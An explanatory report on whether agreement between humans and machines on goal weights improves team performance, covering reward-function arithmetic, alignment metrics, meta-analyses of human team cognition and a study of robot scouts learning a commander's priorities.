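# Value alignment in human-machine teams: does agreement on which goals matter most improve joint performance?

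## Goal weights, and how a difference in them becomes a loss

A human-machine team is a group in which at least one person and at least one machine depend on each other's work to reach a common goal. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the experiments on such teams, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for teams whose machines have some autonomy and a role of their own. This would include a robot that chooses which room of a building to search next, but not a drone under remote control.

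A team's common goal usually contains several smaller ones. A rescue team wants to find people, keep its own members from injury and finish quickly. It can seldom fully achieve all three, so each member needs to rank them by importance. A person's ranking comes from training, instructions and temperament, and a machine's is written in by a designer or learned from data. The two rankings can differ, and it seems natural to expect a team to do better when they match. This expectation matters most when time is short, because the person then has little chance to check what the machine is about to do. Experiments can test whether it holds, but they need to be read with attention to how they define their terms.

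### Weights, rankings and reward functions

A goal weight is a number for how much a gain or loss on one goal counts relative to gains and losses on the others. Weights are easiest to compare when each person's or machine's weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.7 on safety and 0.3 on speed then means that one point of injury matters as much as about 2.3 points of delay. The goal ranking is the order of the weights, regardless of their sizes. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same ranking as 0.7 and 0.3, but with them one point of injury matters as much as nine points of delay.

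A reward function is the formula an agent uses to score outcomes. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, write it in a common form, R(s) = ωᵀΦ(s). Here Φ(s) is a list of features, which are measurable properties of a situation s such as injuries or minutes lost, and ω is a list of weights. The reward is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. A machine that plans with this function looks for the actions with the highest total reward. People have no explicit formula like this, so experimenters assign them weights, ask them for their weights, or infer the weights from their choices.

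In such a team, value alignment is the degree to which the machine's goal weights match those of its human teammate. The wider literature has no settled definition. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, analysed 172 papers on value alignment, 85 of them in full, and found the definitions "diverse and often shallow". Some papers define it as the coordination of objective functions, which is close to matching weights. Others set a broad aim with little guidance on how to reach it, or connect values to social norms, and a few give no definition. One person did all the coding, and the search covered only English-language computer science up to November 2023. However, the screening favoured papers that attempt a definition, so usage across the field is probably even looser. McKinlay and colleagues propose a much broader definition,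 an ongoing process between people and agents that puts abstract values into practice in varied contexts.

Research on teams also uses "alignment" in other senses. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) describes alignment as arising mainly from shared mental models, meaning that teammates have similar and accurate knowledge of the task, the team and what comes next. *Measuring Human-AI Alignment as an Early Indicator for Effective Collaboration* (2026), a position paper on software teams, lists criteria such as clarity about when an agent may act alone and when it must consult a person. It also notes that most existing metrics for mixed teams measure collaboration, not alignment. A result about "alignment" may therefore be irrelevant to goal weights.

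Shared understanding means that each teammate accurately knows the other's goal weights, whether or not the weights match. A firefighter who knows that a robot gives safety less weight than she does can predict where it will take risks and step in. Teammates with identical weights may waste time checking each other if they don't know they agree.

The outcomes also need to be kept separate. Objective team performance is a score that the experimenter computes from what the team achieved. Perceived performance is how well the human members think the team, or they themselves, did. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, which experimenters often measure by questionnaire. A team can rate high on one of these and low on another. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) reports an experiment with 241 people and AI teammates in Hanabi, a cooperative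 card game. The game's final score was a worse predictor of people's preferences among the AI players than other measures, including the diversity of an AI's actions and its ability to team up with other AI players. Preferring a teammate is not quite the same as rating the team's performance, but the result is a reason not to use people's opinions in place of the score.

### One choice, worked in full

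Suppose a person and a robot must enter a building that may hold a threat. They can put on protection first, which is slow, or go straight in, which is fast. The team loses 10 points for an injury and 10 points for the delay. Both teammates know the chance of a threat, d. If there is a threat, the team suffers the injury unless it is protected. The weight on safety is w, and the weight on speed is 1 − w.

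The protected entry brings the delay for certain, so its weighted cost is 10 × (1 − w). The unprotected entry brings the injury with probability d, so its expected weighted cost is 10 × w × d. Protection is the better choice when

1 − w < w × d, which is the same as w > 1/(1 + d).

The threshold is 0.77 at d = 0.3 and 0.59 at d = 0.7. It falls only to 0.5 even when the threat is certain, so with these costs an agent that weights speed above safety never chooses protection. The table shows the rule applied to three pairs of teammates. The loss is the extra cost, measured by the human's weights, of letting the machine decide.

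| Weight on safety (human / machine) | Goal rankings | At d = 0.3 | At d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 / 0.5 | Human puts safety first; machine has a tie | Both go straight in; no loss | Human would protect, machine goes straight in; loss 1.9 |
| 0.9 / 0.6 | Same | Human would protect, machine goes straight in; loss 1.7 | Both protect; no loss |
| 0.45 / 0.55 | Opposite | Both go straight in; no loss | Both go straight in; no loss |

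With weights of 0.7 and 0.5, whether the difference causes a loss depends on the situation. At the low threat level the two teammates behave identically, so an observer could not tell that their weights differ. At d = 0.7, by the person's weights, the protected entry loses 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 points and the unprotected entry loses 0.7 × 0.7 × 10 = 4.9, so the machine's choice of the unprotected entry loses 1.9 more points. An experiment whose situations all fall on the harmless side of the threshold would find no effect of alignment on performance, however far apart the weights were.

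Agreeing on the ranking does not prevent this. Teammates with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 both put safety first, so a questionnaire asking them to rank their goals would show perfect agreement. But at d = 0.3, the person would still protect, at a cost of 1.0, while the machine would go straight in, at a cost to the person of 2.7.

An opposite ranking does not have to do harm either. A person at 0.45 and a machine at 0.55 disagree about which goal comes first but act alike at both threat levels. Their choices differ only when d rises above 0.82, where the machine begins to choose protection. At d = 0.9, the person loses 1.45 points because of that caution. The closeness of these weights partly explains why the opposite ranking can be harmless, but closeness is a poor guide to the loss on any single choice. When the two choices differ, the loss is 10 × |w(1 + d) − 1|, where w is the human's weight,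 so the machine's weight does not affect its size. At d = 0.7, a person at 0.7 loses 1.9 points whether the machine is at 0.58 or 0.1.

Averaged over many choices, the loss changes smoothly rather than in steps. If threat levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the person's average loss is about 0.3 points for the pair at 0.45 and 0.55, 1.1 for the pair at 0.7 and 0.5, and 1.4 for the pair at 0.9 and 0.6. In these examples the average loss is larger when the gap is wider, although the average includes many choices on which the gap made no difference.

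All of this assumes that the machine's choice is carried out, as it is when the machine acts alone or when the person delegates, which means accepting a teammate's decision in place of one's own. A person who knows that the machine will go straight in at d = 0.7 can overrule it, but checking and overruling also take time. For the person at 0.7, doing so is worthwhile only if it adds less than 6.3 points of delay, since 6.3 × 0.3 is about 1.9.

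Time pressure, which is having less time than full deliberation or checking would need, makes such checks harder to justify or rules them out, which should make a difference in weights more harmful. It can also change which choices the teammates disagree about. Suppose that a deadline doubles the penalty for delay to 20 points. At threat level d = 0.7, the threshold then rises from 0.59 to 0.74. The person with a weight of 0.7 now wants to go straight in, and so agrees with the machine, whose weight is 0.5. But the pair with weights of 0.9 and 0.6, who had both chosen protection at that threat level, now disagree, and the person loses 4.3 points as a result. The arithmetic alone therefore does not settle whether alignment matters more when time is short.

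### Whose weights score the team

The losses in the table are calculated with the human's weights, which was a choice. At d = 0.7, the protected entry causes 10 points of delay and no injury, while the unprotected entry causes no delay and an expected 7 points of injury. Delay and injury are different kinds of quantity, so someone has to set an exchange rate between them before the team can be scored. With the human's weight of 0.7, the protected entry is better by 1.9 points. With the machine's weight of 0.5, the protected entry loses 5.0 points and the unprotected entry loses 3.5, so the unprotected entry is better by 1.5. An "objective" score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the team, but it still depends on a judgement about what matters.

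Much of the research on value alignment takes the human's weights as the standard. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, describe the usual setting, in which a person and an agent work together to maximise a reward, but only the person knows the true reward function and the agent has to infer it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, also ask whether a reward function accurately encodes a human stakeholder's preferences. Part of the benefit of alignment follows directly from this standard. A machine with the person's exact weights, the same information and enough skill will pick the act that scores best, because the act is scored with the same weights the machine used to choose it. Experiments are still needed to find out how large the benefit is in a realistic task,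 and whether people behave differently towards a machine that shares their priorities.

Alignment can lower the team's score when an outside rule sets the standard. Suppose the service that employs the team has fixed the weight on safety at 0.5. At d = 0.7, the machine at 0.5 is then right and the person at 0.7 is wrong. Retuning the machine to the person's weight would align their values perfectly but lower the team's score by 1.5 points on each such entry. Medical protocols, rules of engagement and company policies can all serve as the outside rule if they are definite enough. Many are not, and a rule that lists goals without weighting them leaves the weights to whoever applies it. *SEAS researchers expose hidden alignment discretion shaping AI behavior*, a news item from Harvard's engineering school, describes research on how people and language models apply written principles for a model's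 answers. The principles often conflicted, the annotators who judged the answers often overrode what the written rules would suggest, and different models learned very different priorities among values such as helpfulness, safety and freedom of expression.

Sometimes there is no agreed standard. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, argue that alignment always raises the questions of whom an agent is aligned with and on what. A machine may match its owner and conflict with its user, or match an adversary. Without an agreed standard, an experimenter can still report each goal separately, or give the range of weights over which a conclusion holds. For example, at d = 0.7, protection is the better choice for anyone whose weight on safety exceeds 0.59. An experimenter can also mark down any choice that is worse on one goal and no better on the other,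 such as a protected entry by a needlessly long route. These methods cannot rank the two entries for a group whose weights fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Matching weights and matching behaviour

The entry example contains two kinds of match, one between weights and one between acts. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, found a similar division in data. According to Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), the work began with four metrics for how well a person's reward function agrees with an agent's. An experiment with human participants tested the metrics, and a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities behind many measurements, found two components. The first, feature alignment, is the similarity between the features and weights in the two reward functions. The second, policy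 alignment, is the similarity between the courses of action that follow from them.

Sanneman and Shah's 2021 proposal describes four ways to collect such data. They planned to ask people to explain in free text how a robot makes its decisions, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several routes, and demonstrate the best route themselves. The questions about features relate to feature alignment, and the two route tasks to policy alignment.

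Sanneman and colleagues later used one metric of each type. One of them, *feature ranking*, takes every pairwise comparison between weights in two reward functions, such as "safety counts for more than speed". It divides the number of comparisons the functions share by the number of distinct comparisons across both. If one person ranks safety, speed and fuel in that order and another ranks safety, fuel and speed, they share two of four distinct comparisons, so the metric is 0.5.

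*Best demonstration* uses behaviour instead:

BD = 1 − (R(best) − R(chosen)) / (R(best) − R(worst)).

R is the reward under the reference reward function. The formula divides the loss from the chosen course of action by the largest possible loss, then subtracts the result from 1. The 2021 version divided by R(best) alone, which fails when rewards are negative, as costs are. It would score the machine's bad choice in the 0.9 and 0.6 pair at 2.7 on a scale whose maximum should be 1.

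With the human's reward function as the standard, the two metrics can give opposite results for the building entry. The pair at 0.9 and 0.6 has a feature ranking of 1, the highest possible, but at d = 0.3 its best demonstration is 0, the lowest. The pair at 0.45 and 0.55 has a feature ranking of 0 and a best demonstration of 1 at both threat levels. Best demonstration can only be 0 or 1 here because there are only two acts to choose from, and a richer task would give values in between. Even so, policy alignment is clearly closer to performance than feature ranking, which does not take the size of the weights into account. The result of a behavioural test also depends on which situations it includes. For the pair at 0.7 and 0.5, a single trial at d = 0.7 would reveal the difference, but a hundred trials at d = 0.3 would not. *Value Alignment Verification* (2021) studies how to test efficiently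 whether a robot is aligned with a person when both already have a policy or a reward function.

Sanneman and colleagues point out that the same metrics serve two purposes. If the person's reward function is the standard and the agent has tried to learn it, the metrics measure value alignment. If the agent's reward function is the standard and the person has received an explanation of it, they measure the person's half of shared understanding. Their own experiments tested the second use. Participants saw simplified heat maps of the rewards on a grid of 25 squares, ranked the features by importance and then drew the best path they could find. The researchers varied how much each map distorted the true rewards and analysed the answers of 45 people.

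More distortion was associated with worse results on both metrics, more strongly for the ranking (correlations of −0.83 and −0.97 in two versions of the grid) than for the path (−0.68 and −0.63). In a second task, with rewards attached to colours and more complicated maps, distortion was still associated with worse rankings but had no significant correlation with path quality, so a better understanding of what an agent values did not reliably lead to better choices. Sanneman and colleagues attributed the lack of correlation to how the maps displayed the information.

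Understanding also took effort. Participants reported their workload, the mental effort a task demands, on a standard questionnaire called NASA-TLX. In one version of the grid, more complex explanations went with higher workload (a correlation of 0.53). In the other version the link was weak and not significant, though it was clear when the researchers pooled the data from both. The participants had no time limit, whereas a team in a hurry would have to make the same effort in less time.

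### A score for how much each party cares

Kierans and colleagues score the conflict between agents' goals, so they need no standard to measure against. They divide life into problem areas. In each area, an agent holds at most one goal and assigns the area a weight. The score for two agents in one area is the conflict between their goals, from 0 for full compatibility to 1 for mutual exclusion, multiplied by the geometric mean of their weights, √(w₁ × w₂). The overall score is the average over all pairs of agents and then over all areas. Because the geometric mean multiplies the weights, a pair's score is zero if either agent does not care about the area at all, however strongly the other feels.

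Their main worked case has a shopper, a retailer and the retailer's recommendation system. In food shopping, the shopper wants convenience at a low price, the retailer wants profit and the system maximises the value of the basket. The weights are high (0.8, 0.9 and 1.0), but the conflict between each pair of goals is only 0.1, and the area scores 0.09. In household goods, the shopper wants to avoid impulse buying. The shopper's and retailer's weights are lower there (0.6 and 0.7), but the conflict is 0.9 between shopper and system, 0.5 between shopper and retailer, and 0.3 between retailer and system. That area scores 0.42, and the average of the two areas is 0.26. The same three parties are close to agreement on food and far from it on household goods, a difference that a single verdict of "aligned" or "misaligned" would hide.

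Averaging across areas can also hide a conflict that could kill somebody. A second case compares a self-driving car's goals with a pedestrian's in eight areas, including collisions, red lights and speed. The car's weights come from the penalties in a driving simulator, and Kierans and colleagues estimated the pedestrian's. For collisions with pedestrians, the weights are 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian, which gives a score of 0.70 if their goals conflict completely. The other seven areas matter little to the pedestrian, so including them lowers the overall score to 0.21 for one car and one pedestrian.

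The score has a more basic limit for goal weights in a team, because it defines the conflict between two agents with the same goal as zero, whatever weights they attach to it. In the car case both parties want to avoid all eight events, so Kierans and colleagues had to assume some conflict over how to avoid them to get a score above zero. Their model also does not require weights to add up to 1, because scores with normalised weights depended more on the number of areas than on anyone's priorities. The weights therefore express how much an agent cares about an area, but do not set how much of one goal it would give up for another.

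A person and a robot who both want safety and speed would have a conflict score of zero whatever weights they gave those goals, including weights that lose the person 1.7 or 1.9 points at the door of the building. To register the disagreement, a researcher would have to enter "go in protected" and "go straight in" as the conflicting goals. The score would then be zero at some threat levels and above zero at others, as the loss is.

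## Human teams: what agreement on priorities does

The expectation that a team does better when its members share priorities comes from research on all-human teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, trace it to the psychologists Cannon-Bowers and Salas, who noticed that expert teams can often coordinate without talking. They explained this by proposing that the members understand the task and each other in compatible ways, so each can predict what the others will do and need. Most studies of these shared mental models measure agreement about how the work fits together. Agreement about which goals matter most is studied separately, mainly among managers.

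### Shared knowledge of the task

Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000), in *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance*, tested the explanation on 56 pairs of undergraduates, who flew a series of missions in a PC combat flight simulator. Each student separately filled in a grid that compared concepts two at a time. An algorithm turned each student's answers into a network of concepts, and the researchers scored how closely partners' networks matched. The researchers did this once for knowledge of the task and once for knowledge of how the partners work together.

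On both counts, pairs with more similar networks later showed better teamwork and better performance. Teamwork accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance, since similar knowledge had no separate relation to performance once the analysis controlled for teamwork. However, the researchers only measured how similar the partners were and did not vary it experimentally, so a third factor, such as general ability, could have raised similarity, teamwork and performance.

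The grids also do not measure priorities. Two pilots can agree that airspeed and altitude are closely related and still disagree about whether saving the aircraft matters more than finishing the attack.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus combined 65 studies, covering 3,738 teams, in a meta-analysis. After correcting for unreliable measurement, they estimated a correlation of 0.38 between team cognition and performance, which corresponds to about 14% of the variance in performance between teams. Team cognition includes shared mental models and transactive memory, in which members hold different knowledge and know who knows what. The correlation was 0.32 for shared mental models and 0.44 for transactive memory. Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and found that shared mental models had the stronger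 correlation with performance. Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, extended the work to 107 studies and found that the strength of the relation depends partly on who is in the team.

In the 2010 analysis, shared mental models correlated much more strongly with people's judgements of team performance (0.42) than with objective measures such as a simulation score (0.26). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that raters may give credit for signs of shared understanding as well as for results. They add that objective results depend more on events outside the team's control.

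They also tested whether team cognition helps explain performance beyond teamwork and cohesion. Those two factors explained 11.6% of the differences in performance, and adding team cognition raised the figure to 18.4%. Across many studies, then, teamwork does not seem to fully explain the relation between knowledge and performance, unlike in the flight simulator.

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus counted agreement on strategy as part of team cognition, so some of the 65 studies may have concerned priorities, but their analysis gives no separate estimate for such agreement. The nearest category is perceptual cognition, their term for beliefs, attitudes, values and expectations, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. Similarity of this kind had an average correlation with performance of 0.29, close to the 0.31 for similarity in how members organise their knowledge. But the results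 for perceptual similarity varied much more between studies. The range that should contain 80% of the true correlations ran from −0.05 to 0.62, compared with 0.26 to 0.37 for similarity in how members organise knowledge. Depending on the setting, teams with similar beliefs and values do anywhere from no better to much better than other teams.

### Agreement on which goals matter most

Management researchers call agreement on priorities "strategic consensus". In *To agree or not to agree*, Kellermanns, Walter and colleagues (2011) define strategic priorities as the relative weight managers attach to themes such as cost reduction, innovation and differentiation, which is close to what this report means by goal weights. They combined 23 samples, covering 2,089 management teams, and found a corrected correlation of 0.22 between consensus and the organisation's performance. The table shows how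 this correlation changed when they grouped the samples in different ways.

| Samples grouped by | Group | Number of samples | Corrected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What managers agree on | Priorities | 9 | 0.34 | 0.29 to 0.39 |
| | Means and ends | 7 | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.37 |
| Business environment | Stable | 11 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| | Fast-changing | 11 | 0.07 | −0.06 to 0.21 |
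| Who the managers are | Business-unit managers | 3 | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
| | Top management | 16 | 0.18 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| Measure of performance | Opinion | 15 | 0.32 | 0.22 to 0.41 |
| | Objective | 6 | 0.18 | −0.03 to 0.39 |

Agreement on priorities has one of the highest correlations with performance in the table, and results vary across the nine samples about as much as chance alone would produce. Kellermanns and colleagues explain the benefit by how managers carry out decisions. Plans leave many details open, and a manager who understands the reasons behind a plan can settle those details alone in a way that fits what colleagues are doing.

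This is still weak evidence that shared priorities improve objective performance. The analysis doesn't group samples by both type of agreement and type of performance measure, so it gives no figure for how agreement on priorities relates to objective performance. Across all types of agreement, the interval for objective performance includes zero. The contrast between agreement on priorities and agreement on means and ends is also uncertain, because the two intervals overlap and because "ends" are also goals, though more specific ones. Kellermanns and colleagues ask whether consensus on priorities is a better measure or whether the studies that used it were simply better suited to their settings. A correlation also can't show whether agreement or success came first, and success may make managers agree.

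How researchers measured agreement may matter too. The correlation was 0.25 when they measured how far managers' views were from those of one influential person, often the chief executive, and 0.11 when they measured the spread of opinion in the whole group, although these intervals overlap as well. The first measure is more like value alignment with a particular human.

Agreement can also have drawbacks. A group that values harmony too highly may suppress doubts and reach a worse decision. Kellermanns and colleagues warn that managers may agree only on priorities unimportant for success.

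### When there is no time to talk

The argument for shared priorities seems strongest when time is short. Lim and Klein (2006) theorize that people with similar mental models can anticipate each other's responses when they have little opportunity to talk or debate. The same reasoning applies to priorities.

Suppose two firefighters, instead of a person and a robot, reach the door of the building that may hold a threat. If they have a minute, one can ask whether to put on protection, and a difference in their weights leads only to a short discussion. If they don't, each acts on what she expects the other to do, and finds out she was wrong only after her partner has gone in. To predict her partner's choice, she needs some idea of her partner's weights, and the easiest assumption is that they match her own. If they do, and both know the threat level, she predicts correctly every time. If her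 weight on safety is 0.7 and her partner's is 0.5, she is wrong on 57% of entries, assuming threat levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, she is wrong on 18%.

If she knew her partner's weights, she would not be surprised, but her partner would still go in when she thinks it is too dangerous. Sharing the same weights prevents both the surprise and the disagreement, as long as each partner knows the other has the same weights.

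The meta-analyses do not show the pattern that this argument predicts. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that the correlation between shared mental models and performance was weakest in action teams, at 0.25, compared with 0.40 in teams that mainly make decisions and 0.52 in project teams (based on only three studies). They had expected similar and accurate models to matter most in action teams, such as surgical and military teams, whose tasks are time-sensitive. Shared models were, however, more strongly correlated with better teamwork in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams (0.15).

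The figures for managers are also evidence against the argument, with a correlation of 0.33 in stable environments and 0.07 in fast-changing ones. Kellermanns and colleagues think that close agreement may keep managers from considering alternatives when something unexpected happens. But none of these comparisons isolates time pressure. Surgical teams and design teams differ in many ways besides speed, and managers in a fast-changing market usually still have time to meet.

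The US Navy sponsored more direct experiments after serious mistakes at sea. Researchers at the contractor Alphatech, including Entin and Serfaty, designed one of them, the Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training (TACT) experiment. They expected good teams under stress to move from explicit coordination, where members ask for what they need, to implicit coordination, where members provide it without being asked. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, explains that this shift depends on a shared picture of the situation, including common knowledge of priorities, and on knowing teammates' tasks and abilities.

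*The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* (Green, 1994) describes the part of TACT held at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. Thirty students formed six teams of five and took the roles of a warship's combat information centre in a simulated Arabian Gulf. Each team played one low-stress and one high-stress scenario before the training stage and two more after it. Two teams served as controls. Two learned to recognise stress, anticipate each other's needs and help overloaded colleagues. The remaining two learned the same skills and how to use regular summaries from their leader, the tactical action officer. After each summary, members needed to report only what departed from it.

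Green concluded that the training significantly changed how well the teams performed, but found no conclusive effect of the stress level. With two teams in each condition, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Much of the evidence on performance came from observers' ratings, so it was not purely objective.

Sperry used the TACT data to compare the best teams with the others. High stress made teams less team-oriented and worsened their communication and coordination, which can happen even if their performance doesn't decline. The best teams had better teamwork skills and more confidence in their leader, but they also reported a higher workload. The effort of anticipating what others need may explain this, although the best teams may also have been doing more.

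Sperry studied implicit coordination by comparing how often team members passed on information with how often they requested it. A team that passes on 30 pieces of information for every 10 requests has an anticipation ratio of 3. A high ratio suggests that members know what their colleagues need. The ratio does not measure whether they would make the same choice between two goals, so it cannot show how much of the coordination depends on shared priorities.

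### Agreeing on something false

Members of a team can have identical mental models that are all wrong. Researchers therefore distinguish similarity, the match between members' models, from accuracy, the match with a correct model, which usually comes from an expert. In the 2010 meta-analysis, the correlation with performance was 0.30 for similarity and 0.34 for accuracy. For objective measures of performance, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.30. The confidence intervals overlap too much to show that accuracy matters more. But the results for similarity varied more across studies, which would make sense if sharing a model helps mainly when the model is accurate. The two are also hard to separate in practice, because members whose models are all accurate also have similar models.

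In an earlier Alphatech experiment, Situational Assessment in Navy Teams, researchers studied how feedback about the leader's current assessment affected teams. According to Sperry, the feedback reduced explicit coordination, as implicit coordination is supposed to do, but it also increased errors. It had no effect on the workload that members reported.

Sperry also recounts how the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. Relying on subordinates' reports, an officer told the captain that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed, as if to attack. The officer had not confirmed the reports, though a glance at the display in front of him would have shown that the aircraft was climbing. The failure was in what the crew believed about the aircraft, and nothing in this account suggests that they disagreed about priorities.

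The same thing can happen at the door of the building. Two firefighters who both give safety a weight of 0.7 will go straight in if they both think the threat level is 0.3. If the threat level is really 0.7, they lose 1.9 points by their own weights, the same amount that the person with a safety weight of 0.7 lost by leaving the choice to a machine with a weight of 0.5.

Accuracy is harder to define for priorities than for facts, because the weights an expert gives to different goals are correct only if the team accepts them as the standard. It is easier to check whether team members know each other's weights, because their guesses can be compared with the actual weights.

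Sanneman and colleagues did a similar check with a machine, testing how well people understood an agent's rewards from heat maps. Their participants worked alone, however, so the study could not relate understanding to team performance. Studies of human teams do measure team performance, but most of them observe existing agreement rather than vary it. With a machine, an experimenter can set the goal weights, give some people a machine that shares their priorities and others one that does not, and compare how the teams perform.

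## The scout exploration game: robots that learn a commander's priorities

Designers seldom know a user's goal weights in advance, so a machine usually has to learn them. In *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested whether robots can do this within a single game. They gave people a set of weights that the robots had to infer. They argue that this ability matters because, when a team's goals differ in importance, robots that misread their teammate's values or fail to explain their own decisions could undermine the team's performance.

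### One commander and three scouts

A participant plays a commander who leads three robot scouts across a 20-by-20-tile map. The scouts must find a safe path from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. Each tile stays hidden until a scout gets close. Along the way the scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices that may be bombs, exploring tiles, and collecting gold bricks, which count as resources. The goals conflict; for example, a detour to a gold brick takes time.

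The commander receives four weights, one for each goal, that sum to 1. The scouts do not see them. Yuan and colleagues wrote seven sets of weights. Four have one dominant goal, two have two equally important goals, and one gives weight to every goal except resources. They measure the team's performance by applying the commander's weights to its results on the four goals. Because they chose the weights, they could compare the scouts' guesses with the true values.

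In each round, each of the three scouts proposes a route, and the commander accepts or rejects each one. A scout follows an accepted route as far as the terrain allows. If its route is rejected, it makes a new plan and carries it out without asking again. The rules allow only one set of proposals per round because a commander who could keep rejecting routes until the perfect one appeared would in effect be controlling the scouts directly.

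Each side therefore depends on the other. Only the robots interact with the physical world, and only the person has the true weights, according to *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a doctoral thesis that includes the same study. The second restriction is artificial, because a commander could easily have typed in four percentages. It stands in for situations where people's needs are too varied to program beforehand, or where people and machines represent values too differently for people to pass them on directly.

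### How the scouts infer the weights

The scouts start with a weight of 0.25 on every goal. They simulate many possible plans, predict how each will score on the four goals, and choose the plan with the highest weighted sum, using their current estimate of the commander's weights. The three proposals come from this plan. The scouts could propose the routes whose acceptance or rejection would teach them most, but those tend to be the routes they are least sure about, and Yuan and colleagues worried that such proposals would make the scouts seem unreliable. Proposing the best plan also reveals the current estimate. If the scouts ignore suspicious devices in all three proposals, a commander who cares about devices can see that the estimate is wrong.

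The scouts interpret the commander's answers in two ways. The literal reading treats an answer as a judgement on the route. It gives the probability that the commander accepts a proposal as

P(accept) = exp(β θ·f₁) / [exp(β θ·f₁) + exp(β θ·f₀)].

Here θ is the list of estimated weights, f₁ is the expected outcome on the four goals if the team's plan includes the route, and f₀ is the expected outcome if it does not. β sets how consistently the commander picks the better option. After each answer, the scouts adjust their estimated weights to make that answer more probable, keeping the sum at 1.

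Suppose including a route takes two more units of time but explores one more unit of the map and collects three more units of resources. With equal weights, the route is worth 0.25 × (−2 + 1 + 3) = 0.5 points, and with β = 1 the scouts estimate a 62% probability that the commander will accept it. If the commander rejects it, one update with a step size of 0.05 raises the weight on time from 0.25 to 0.33 and lowers the weight on resources from 0.25 to 0.17. An acceptance would have moved these weights to 0.20 and 0.30. The rejection changes the estimate more because the scouts had given it a lower probability, 38%.

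The teaching reading assumes that the commander knows the scouts are learning and chooses answers to help them. Someone who asks for warm coffee probably does not want it hot, because otherwise they would have said "hot". In the same way, the scouts can learn from the answers that the commander did not give. With three proposals there are eight possible answers, and the scouts work out how each would have changed their estimate under the literal reading. The probability of an answer is then

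P(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ ‖θ′ − θ*‖²),

where θ′ is the estimate that the answer would produce, θ* is the commander's true list of weights, and β₂ sets how reliably the commander picks the most instructive answer. The scouts do not know θ*, so they use the result of the literal update in its place. They then take a further step towards the answer they received and away from the alternatives. In the example, with a single proposal and β₂ = 10, this extra step raises the weight on time from 0.33 to 0.38.

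In the teaching reading, the scouts model what the commander believes about them. They assume that the commander knows their current estimate and understands the literal update. They could also model what the commander thinks about the teaching reading, and so on indefinitely, but Yuan and colleagues stop at one level because people can manage about one level of this reasoning.

During the game, participants also moved four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' weights were. The scouts never used these answers. Their model of the commander's beliefs was an assumption about commanders in general, so it could be wrong about any particular commander.

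### What the scouts explain

Yuan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups, which differed only in how the scouts presented their proposals. In the proposal-only group, a scout showed its route on the map with a plain description. In the brief-explanation group, it also stated the route's main benefit, such as being in the top 1% of sampled routes for saving time. In the full-explanation group, it also gave the drawbacks, such as less exploration and fewer resources, and showed how the scouts' estimate of the weights was changing.

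The system adapted the wording of its explanations to each person. Participants rated their satisfaction after every round, and a statistical model used the ratings to track which kinds of explanation they currently preferred. The system then picked a matching sentence template and filled in the details. It also shortened messages when repeating them, as people do in conversation.

### What the experiment found

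The participants were students at two campuses of the University of California. Yuan and colleagues excluded 32 of the 167 who passed a test on the rules, 19 for failing attention checks and 13 as statistical outliers, which left 45 in each group. The outliers had unusually high or low alignment scores at some point in the game, and seven of them were in the full-explanation group. Because alignment was the outcome under study, removing its extreme values can make differences between groups look more certain than they are.

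The researchers measured alignment with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings. Four goals form six pairs, and without ties τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by six. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and unrelated rankings average 0. The researchers calculated τ between the scouts' estimate and the commander's true weights, and again between the commander's guess at the scouts' estimate and their actual estimate. They use "two-way value alignment" to mean that both scores rise.

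| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouts' estimate against the commander's true weights (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Change in commanders' accuracy about the scouts, start to end | None detected (p = 0.78) | Improved (p = 0.002) | Improved (p = 0.007) |
| Point where commanders' accuracy levelled off | No improvement | 75% of the game | 50% of the game |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
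| Average playing time in minutes | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

The scouts' estimates improved in all three groups, but more in the two groups with explanations. The difference between groups was already significant a quarter of the way into the game (F(2,132) = 19.1, p < 0.001) and remained so at the end (F = 11.6, p < 0.001). The scouts used the same learning method throughout, so the commanders must have given more useful answers when they had explanations. Commanders can't easily tell what a route is good for from a line on a map, and if they misjudge it, they give the scouts a misleading answer.

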